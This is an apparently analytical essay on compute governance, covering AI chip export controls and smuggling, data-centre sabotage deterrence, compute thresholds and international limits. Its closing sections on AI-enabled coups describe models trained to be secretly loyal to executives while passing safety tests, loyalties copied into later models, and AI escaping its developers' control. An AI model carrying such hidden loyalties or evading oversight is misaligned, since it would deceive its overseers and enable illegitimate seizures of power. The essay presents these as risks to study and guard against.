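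Few of these chips have reached China. BIS had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026, but the records listed them as not shipped (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Tencent alone had permission to buy 150,000 (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*). In July, Li still described deliveries as negligible (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending in October, but about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing was restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s but gave no reason (The Straits Times,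 *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models in data centres there and planned to take the models home. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this by requiring a licence when a data centre anywhere gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. It can also apply to chips already in place if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

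Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also covers outsiders who use the chips to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). But The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes that it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to say that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it this power.

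### Compute as a strategic resource

In *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compares compute to oil and steel. IAPS argues that compute, like oil, is scarce, valuable to both economies and armies, and concentrated enough for states to control. A lack of oil constrained Germany in the Second World War, and Japan after an American embargo in 1941. Leading AI chips come from even fewer sources than oil did. IAPS also expects compute to stay important as AI agents improve, because those who own compute may be able to turn it directly into many kinds of mental work.

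However, chips keep working for years, unlike the oil that armies burn. By ChinaTalk's rough estimate, China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. These could run 28 million human-level AI workers at ten copies per chip, or 560,000 if each worker needed as much compute as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. An embargo that began after human-level AI arrived would leave all of these workers running and only limit the growth of China's AI workforce. Withholding lithography machines also limits that growth, much as a shortage of steel mills limits how many ships a country can build.

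The 1941 embargo also suggests that withholding chips could raise the risk of war. Japan attacked the United States later that year, partly so that it could seize oil fields in South-East Asia. If China can't buy TSMC's best chips, it loses less from a war over Taiwan that would cut off everybody else's supply. It would still lose a great deal, because its economy uses many ordinary chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

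*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes chip controls as half of a strategy to widen the compute gap. The controls slow the growth of China's computing power while American investment speeds up the growth of America's. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. But it considers these totals less important than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the best American laboratories. By combining smuggled chips, weakened American chips and Chinese chips, China could probably match a cluster of 100,000 chips and perhaps one of 500,000. That would no longer be enough if training a leading model took millions of chips by 2030.

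CSIS's argument is mainly about the computing power needed to reach human-level AI, so it becomes much weaker once better algorithms, or a published or stolen model, bring such AI within China's reach. IAPS's argument depends on how many chips a country can use, so it would still apply. After human-level AI, the best argument for withholding chips is that it keeps a rival's AI workforce smaller, which is worthwhile only if extra AI workers are useful.

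### Whether controls make China self-sufficient

Critics argue that controls push China to build its own chip industry. IAPS quotes John Villasenor of Brookings, who expects China eventually to have both its own leading chips and the efficient algorithms it developed while chips were scarce. IAPS replies that if scarcity were an advantage overall, countries would put tariffs on AI chips and companies would sell the ones they have. Beijing's limits on the H200 resemble such a tariff, and they suggest that China will accept less compute now to give Huawei customers.

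Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese firms will supply 86% of their home market by 2030.

But a large share of the Chinese market may be a small amount of compute. In estimates updated in September 2026, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output for the year at 1.5 million AI chips, with the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's at 5.9 million chips, with the power of 23 million H100s. Measured in compute, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the top of Epoch's range. Even that output relies on foreign parts and slower memory, because only about 240,000 of the Huawei chips use high-bandwidth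 memory made in China.

Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make. Epoch divides the gap for such chips into two parts:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
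| Total compute produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Chinese memory production grows quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, it would still produce only 11% as much compute as Nvidia. If Chinese memory factories expanded very quickly by 2030, Epoch estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at most 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

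These figures cover Huawei alone. Epoch assumes that other Chinese designers will get about a third of the memory from China's largest producer in 2028, so China's total output might be 50% larger than Huawei's. The figures are also based on peak arithmetic performance. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's share in 2028 is about 3%. Huawei's software widens the gap in practice. DeepSeek, for example, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Other analysts are more optimistic about Chinese production. The investment firm Bernstein forecasts that supply could exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to Wccftech, but this is hard to reconcile with Epoch's memory figures unless demand for Chinese chips stays low.

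The critics are probably right that controls on finished chips help Huawei, because they bring it customers whose complaints can improve its software. But controls on lithography and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make. Selling chips to China would increase its compute much sooner than its own factories could. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce at home until at least 2028. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. If they arrive, the argument about self-sufficiency will become much stronger.

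### Smuggling

Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its total of 660,000 H100-equivalents comes from combining two methods. The first starts with alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate sellers, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false claims, chips that never reached China and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each seems to sell. The methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. The greatest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

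The largest alleged case involves $2.5 billion of servers from the American company Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse several employees of sending them to China through a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China.

Customs records give some independent support. Epoch AI found that in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted of the same mix of chips as the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch's median estimate. But the gap doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries may classify the same goods differently or disagree about where a shipment began. C4ADS (2026), a group that uses public records to investigate illicit trade, also found a consistent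 pattern of chip movements and thinks the total is almost certainly higher than its count.

Smuggling weakens the controls but doesn't defeat them. Removing a third of China's compute would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute by half. Under the Institute for Progress's assumptions about how compute affects capability, that would put China about two months further behind. It would also leave China with a third fewer AI workers, which would matter more after human-level AI.

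### Whether adoption matters more

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief objects that withholding chips treats AI like the atomic bomb, which a country either has or does not have. AI improves gradually, and no single threshold gives its owner a decisive or permanent advantage. The article argues that the economic gains go to whoever spreads AI through industry first, and that China is probably ahead. China installs 54% of the world's industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. An American military supplier, by contrast, can wait more than a year to get an AI model approved.

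The lack of a threshold weakens the case for doing whatever it takes to win a race, but chips still matter. If advantages grow gradually, each chip a rival lacks reduces the work it can do. Adoption also requires compute. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded 700 million times, which the article cites as a Chinese success, but users still need chips to run them.

However, where a shortage of robots and power stations limits production, the United States would gain more from using its own AI than from withholding a few more chips. The objection also means that, if no level of AI secures the lead permanently, the United States would have to maintain the controls for as long as it wanted the advantage, while smugglers and Chinese manufacturers kept looking for ways around them.

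### Too slow or too late

Another objection is that chip policy cannot work no matter when human-level AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, today's factories and orders already largely determine who will have the chips. TSMC, for example, took more than four years to start production at its first Arizona plant after announcing it in 2020. If human-level AI arrives after 2035, China may have its own lithography machines by then, which would make the controls ineffective.

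The first half of this objection is right about new factories and new limits on equipment, but not about chip sales. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year and a rival got no new chips for two years, its share would fall to about a sixth of its former level. The existing limits on lithography also date from before 2024 and already restrict what SMIC can make.

The second half is harder to answer because nobody can reliably forecast Chinese chipmaking ten years ahead. Withholding chips therefore seems most useful if human-level AI arrives between about 2027 and the mid-2030s. Even then, the effect may fade faster than past experience suggests, because China could use AI systems as engineers to work on lithography, although it would still need to build and test extremely precise machines. The United States would have more of these AI engineers improving chips at the same time.

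### Data centres as targets

A state can also reduce a rival's compute by damaging chips the rival already has. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of such damage could prevent a race to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

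Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. The rival might use the system to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it, so the state would rather sabotage the project than wait. It could begin with spying and covert hacking to spoil a training run, then attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. A rival that expects this has a reason not to try for dominance. They think states are already roughly in this position, and recommend making it more stable by agreeing which actions would provoke which responses and by building data centres away from cities.

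Large training clusters are good targets for such threats because they are visible from space, draw as much power as a city and take about two years to build. The chips may take longer to replace if the attacker's allies control the supply.

Critics, including researchers at RAND and IAPS, doubt that the analogy with nuclear weapons holds. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI research advances gradually, with no obvious point at which an attack would be justified. A state might also miss the most important advances, because better algorithms can speed up research on chips that were already running. Defenders of MAIM reply that some uncertainty about when a rival will act can encourage caution, as it does in nuclear deterrence. But uncertainty could also lead to an attack on a harmless project.

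Sabotage may also achieve too little. An attack on a data centre might delay one project by months, especially if the developer kept copies of its model elsewhere, whereas nuclear retaliation would destroy much of a country. Bombing a site in a nuclear-armed country could also start a much larger war, so rivals may not believe the threat. The threat could also encourage states to hide or disperse their clusters. CSIS suggests that China could conceal large clusters at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where heavy electricity use would attract little attention.

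MAIM would probably work better before human-level AI than after it. An attack can interrupt a training run, but once a developer has finished a model, around 45 chips may be enough to keep a copy running. To shrink the leader's AI workforce, an attacker would have to destroy a large share of its chips. Losing a site as large as Colossus 2 would do the leader serious damage, but it could make its workforce much harder to destroy by spreading it over many smaller sites.

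## Using compute to regulate AI, and the danger of leaving it in few hands

Governments can also base rules for AI developers on their use of chips, through domestic law or agreements with other states, an approach researchers call compute governance. It is easiest when a few firms own most of the chips, because regulators then have few firms to watch. Once AI reaches human level, however, systems running on those chips could do people's work, so whoever controlled the chips might no longer need other people's cooperation to take or keep power.

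### Why regulators look at chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models, which people can copy at almost no cost. They give compute four properties:

- It is detectable. A large AI data centre holds tens of thousands of chips and draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes.
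- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and measure their speed and memory.
- Its supply is concentrated. TSMC makes most of the leading chips, using machines that only ASML sells.

They see three uses for these properties. Visibility means knowing who trains and runs large models, for instance through reports from cloud companies or an international register of chips. Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what, for example by subsidising defensive research or slowing AI progress as a whole. Enforcement means making it hard to break the rules, perhaps with chips that cannot join a large cluster, or with a system that lets a risky training run start only if several parties approve. The co-authors disagree about which of these policies are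 desirable.

Human-level AI would affect the four properties differently. Officials could still detect a large AI workforce, but not a single copy. A system that fits on 45 H100s would draw about 45 kilowatts, an ordinary load for a commercial building. A million AI workers at ten per chip would need 100,000 chips and about 100 megawatts, although their owner could spread the chips over many smaller sites. Even when officials know where a data centre is, they cannot tell from outside which models it runs.

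Chips would remain excludable after human-level AI, because two actors could not use the same chip at the same time. A cloud company could cut off a customer whose AI workers were doing something dangerous. But a chip maker has much less control over chips it has already sold.

Regulators could count chips as easily as before but would learn less from the count. An inspector who found 100,000 H100s would not know whether they could run 20,000 human-level workers or a million, and better software could change that number within months.

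Supply would probably stay concentrated for some years, even if AI engineers helped rivals develop their own chipmaking machines. During that time governments could track new chips, but concentrated supply would not help them find chips already installed.

Sastry and colleagues want governments to regulate how developers build models as well as how people use them, because a stolen or published model can run on few chips in places no regulator knows about. Human-level AI makes that argument more urgent. But rules on training have to come before the model exists, and once somebody has published a human-level system, regulators can only try to control the chips that run it.

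### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, ensure cybersecurity and report serious incidents.

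A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its 16-bit peak reaches the European threshold in about three days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about four weeks. An American executive order used the 10²⁶ threshold from October 2023 until it was revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to tell the government about training runs above that threshold and to share the results of safety tests.

Some American states have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). It requires transparency and incident reports, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and sets penalties of up to $1 million. That is very little to a company that spends billions a year on compute, so the law probably relies more on publicity than on fines. New York has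 a similar transparency law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois has passed SB 315, under which auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework.

Compute is easy to measure in principle, but so far these laws mostly rely on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify how much compute a training run used, or whether a developer had disclosed all its relevant runs.

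### Whether training compute is the right measure

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best first filter available. It tends to rise with a model's abilities, and therefore with the damage the model could do. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler think a model above the threshold should get closer scrutiny, but that test results, not compute, should determine which safety measures it needs.

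*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Hooker points out that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Better data and training methods let small models catch up, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. No government has explained why it chose a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

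Hooker's examples weaken the case for a permanent threshold more than the case for a filter. They compare newer models with older ones by number of parameters, which is only one part of training compute. This shows that methods improve, but not that compute makes no difference between models built at the same time. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role of thresholds in existing laws. But they agree with her that nobody knows the right level. They see more efficient training as a reason to lower the threshold, while evidence that models above it are harmless would be a reason to raise it.

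Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts each year to cover a given percentage of new models, and would add other measurements to form an index of risk. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable as the number of large models grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. But a percentage only covers the models that are large for their year. If a certain level of skill in biology is dangerous, it stays dangerous when ordinary models reach it, and by then the threshold would be too high to cover them. A percentage-based threshold therefore suits dangers that come from having the most capable AI, but a fixed or falling threshold is better for dangers posed by any model that reaches a certain level of skill.

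Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute is out of date. They gave it because later training was usually about 1% of the total. Reinforcement learning and similar techniques now take up so much of developers' compute that a rule that left them out would miss much of what makes a model capable. The AI Act's preamble already counts them.

The compute a model uses after training is a larger gap. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵, yet matched the reported performance of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Including inference in the threshold would be difficult, because the total would then depend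 on how much each customer used the model. OpenAI's inference probably used 10²⁵ FLOP every one to five days in September 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates of its output and of GPT-5's compute per token.

### Reforms proposed in 2026

Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. Developers would declare the most reasoning a customer can buy for one request, test for dangerous abilities at that maximum, and keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses for auditors to read. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can let it reason for as long as they like. The records also help auditors only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which researchers cannot yet guarantee.

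*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially, which is encouraging for domestic law, where companies usually cooperate. But Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a technically capable state that runs its own models and wants to cheat. Monitoring inference also intrudes more on privacy than monitoring training, because it involves what individual users ask.

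Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a US federal bill that would require the leading developers to hire independent auditors licensed by a government body. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, which goes further than the Illinois law. Under the draft, companies would not have to follow the auditors' advice.

None of these reforms would limit how many AI workers a company could run. A rule on total chips might do this better than a rule on training. The revoked American order also required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. But AI workers can operate from separate buildings, so a regulator would have to add up all the chips an owner or tenant controls, not just those in one cluster. Heim suggested something like this in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an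 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he spoke of registering everybody with more than 5,000 chips.

### Agreements to limit AI between countries

A country that slows its own developers may let others overtake them, so several groups have drafted international limits based on compute. The strictest proposal comes from MIRI, which wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before people know how to do so safely. Its 2025 draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, monitor training from 10²² FLOP up, and require registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

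*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these limits with those of three other 2025 proposals: a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table, calculated from earlier figures, assumes that the first human-level system takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, the middle of the range that trends suggest, and that the requirement then falls between threefold and tenfold a year.

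| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Oversight of training from (FLOP) | Oversight of clusters from | Years until human-level training fits under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 H100s | 5 to 10 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not specified | Not specified | 4 to 8 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 100 H100s | 2 to 4 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 1,000 H100s | 2 to 4 |

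The best models of late 2026 probably took around 10²⁷ FLOP to train, so the two looser bans would hold developers at about the present level. MIRI's ban would limit them to a thousandth of that, which would rule out training even a model like DeepSeek-V3.

If AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast, training a human-level AI would take little enough compute to fall below the limit in MIRI's ban within six months to a year. An agreement would probably slow such progress, because developers would have less compute for experiments and no newer models to copy. MIRI's draft also restricts research into more efficient methods. This would be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because it is much easier to verify where 100,000 chips are than what a few researchers have worked out.

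MIRI's limit on clusters would matter more than its limit on training if a human-level model had already leaked. A system that needed 45 H100s would be above the limit of 16, so anyone running it would have to register. If better engineering cut the number of chips needed to 15, nobody would have to register. A copy that ran on a gaming PC, as Byrnes thinks possible, would be far below any limit in the table.

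### What inspectors would have to find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking such an agreement into three parts. Inspectors must make sure that known chips are not used for anything forbidden, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that nobody has a hidden store of old ones.

Known chips are the easiest to deal with. Under MIRI's draft, owners would move them to monitored sites, where inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. New chips are also manageable while so few factories can make them, since inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a monitored site.

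Hidden chips are harder to regulate. Epoch AI's data link about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a particular company, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. At ten human-level AI workers per chip, that would be enough to run ten million.

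Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, because these draw around 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is about 600 times lower, so its agreement would have to rely on honest declarations, sales records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the part most likely to fail as violations come to need less compute. Their figure for satellites rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

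### Pacing automated research

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

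The statement calls for international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but sets no limits itself. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that such tools have to come first because a company or country that slows down alone risks losing its lead, so each would need a way to check that the others were slowing down too.

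This would require different checks from MIRI's ban. Inspectors who only measured training runs could miss a company whose AI systems were rapidly finding better algorithms using the chips it already had. They would need to know how much compute went to AI researchers and their experiments rather than to customers. Laboratories do not systematically report this, and an AI improving a model may look to an outsider much like one writing software for a bank. Inspectors would therefore need access to the developers' own records.

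A falling entry requirement would hurt this kind of agreement less at first, because the agreement targets the few developers with the best AI, who will probably still need far more chips than anyone else. But if a hundred developers could automate AI research, all of them would have to join. Otherwise, the leaders could slow down only until the outsiders caught up.

In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) expects small and open-weight models to undermine rules built around large clusters, and wants governments to prepare other methods, including tighter control over who can get advanced algorithms and better information security. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Heim also treated compute governance as a way to buy time. He and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought that once anyone could build dangerous AI, the lasting defence would be for governments and other legitimate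 actors to use much better AI to counter misuse. They found this frightening, since people would be too slow to take part. It would also require the rest of the world to trust whoever held the best AI and the most chips.

### A workforce that needs no consent

People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow their orders, officials to carry out their decisions, and enough of the population to go along. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this safeguard, even in established democracies, and let a very small group or a single person take control.

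They describe three ways this could happen. In the first, the head of a government or army could replace staff with AI systems that obeyed only that person. The leader would then not need soldiers to agree to fire on a crowd, and there would be no officials who could resign or tell a newspaper.

The leaders of an AI company could also train a system to be secretly loyal to them. It would pass its safety tests, and customers, including the armed forces, would use it. If AI systems had built it, they could pass the same loyalty on to later models. Buyers would be especially exposed if there were only one or two suppliers, since a single corrupted model could end up in many institutions.

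A few insiders could also have sole access to AI that was better than any human team at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. This route depends most on compute. Colossus 2 could run between 300,000 and 15 million human-level workers, depending on the estimate. By comparison, the United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty. Even the lower estimate would give a conspiracy far more skilled workers than any has ever had, and they could all work in secret for one person.

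### What could stop such a coup

The argument assumes that AI systems would reliably do what the plotters wanted. If developers cannot control their systems well enough, plotters could not rely on them either, although the systems might be dangerous in other ways.

Competition could also prevent anyone from having sole access to advanced AI. Several American companies have models of similar quality, and Chinese developers are only months behind. Other companies, the courts and the opposition could then use their own AI to uncover a plot. This is a good reply as long as AI progress continues at its present pace. It would fail if automated research turned a lead of a few months into a very large one, or if a government merged the leading companies into a single project.

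The plotters would also need robots, or people who still followed orders, to occupy a parliament, because AI workers on a server cannot do it. No army could replace most of its soldiers with robots within a year or two of human-level AI, so a coup by machines alone is unlikely at first. But a head of government who already commanded the police and the army would need less additional force. AI could identify opponents, run the administration during a strike and help keep the remaining human staff loyal.

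Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that control over computing power was fairly widely distributed, and that existing providers did not seem to use their power for political ends. Ownership has since become more concentrated. The providers' restraint so far is also weak evidence of how they will behave in future, because none of them has yet had a workforce of human-level AIs to misuse.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential risks from AI, because humanity could never recover from it. Even a low probability of a coup leading to such a regime would therefore justify precautions, as long as they did not create a worse danger.

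### Safeguards against concentrated power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to train their models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the company's executives and the head of government. They say companies should also enforce those rules internally, have outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and give several independent groups access to their most capable systems. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

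Several tools for regulating compute could also help prevent the few people who control it from misusing it. Records of a model's reasoning, which Caparelli Piochi proposes for high-risk uses, could show whether an executive had asked it to plan something illegal. Requiring several parties to approve each large training run would prevent one person from secretly building a model loyal to them, and a similar requirement might work for large AI workforces. Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties as well as dangerous skills, but they would need the power to act on what they found.

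The regulator would also gain power. MIRI's agreement would gather chips into monitored sites where an operator could cut the power to all of them at once. Whoever controlled that switch could stop a dangerous project, or disable the AI workforce of a rival company or an opposition movement. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments or powerful companies could abuse such controls, and that hackers could exploit them. They suggest leaving small-scale and ordinary computing alone, reviewing every threshold at least once a year, and protecting whistleblowers. AI chips for data centres made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so rules covering only those chips would leave nearly all computing untouched.

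That protection would weaken as dangerous systems came to need fewer chips. If a few chips were enough, a government could either leave small owners alone and accept the risk, or monitor them and build a surveillance system that would help a future dictator. It might do better to spend on defences that don't require surveillance, such as fixing software flaws and preparing for pandemics.

### One holder or many

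RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) uses eight scenarios to explore how the effects of AGI could depend on whether a few actors or many develop it. In the centralised scenarios, the United States or a rival such as China could gain a commanding advantage. In the dispersed ones, many states and companies might share power, or the world might become less stable as more of them acquired dangerous abilities. The scenarios are meant to help governments plan and don't show how likely each outcome is.

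Centralised AGI would make it easier to protect a model from theft and to slow down when tests revealed a problem. It would also leave fewer people able to stop the project's leaders, or to notice that their AI had escaped control. Dispersed AGI would give more groups the means to resist a coup. But it would make it more likely that somebody would use AI to build a biological weapon, and many more parties would have to sign any agreement.

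The risk that many people could misuse AI depends mainly on the minimum compute needed to do so, while the risk that one group could dominate the rest depends more on how much more compute that group has. The world could face both risks at once, because a university might have enough chips to help somebody design a pathogen but far too few to resist the owner of Colossus 2.

Spreading chip ownership more evenly would reduce the risk of domination, but would do nothing about small groups that needed only one copy of a model to cause harm. Governments could spread access without publishing models by guaranteeing courts, legislatures, opposition parties and allied states each a share of the compute in well-protected data centres, where they could run human-level systems under their own control. Inspectors could still watch for forbidden uses, and no single company or official would have the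 only large AI workforce. This would work only if nobody could unilaterally switch off another group's share, and the arrangement would have to be in place before one group had enough AI workers to refuse it.
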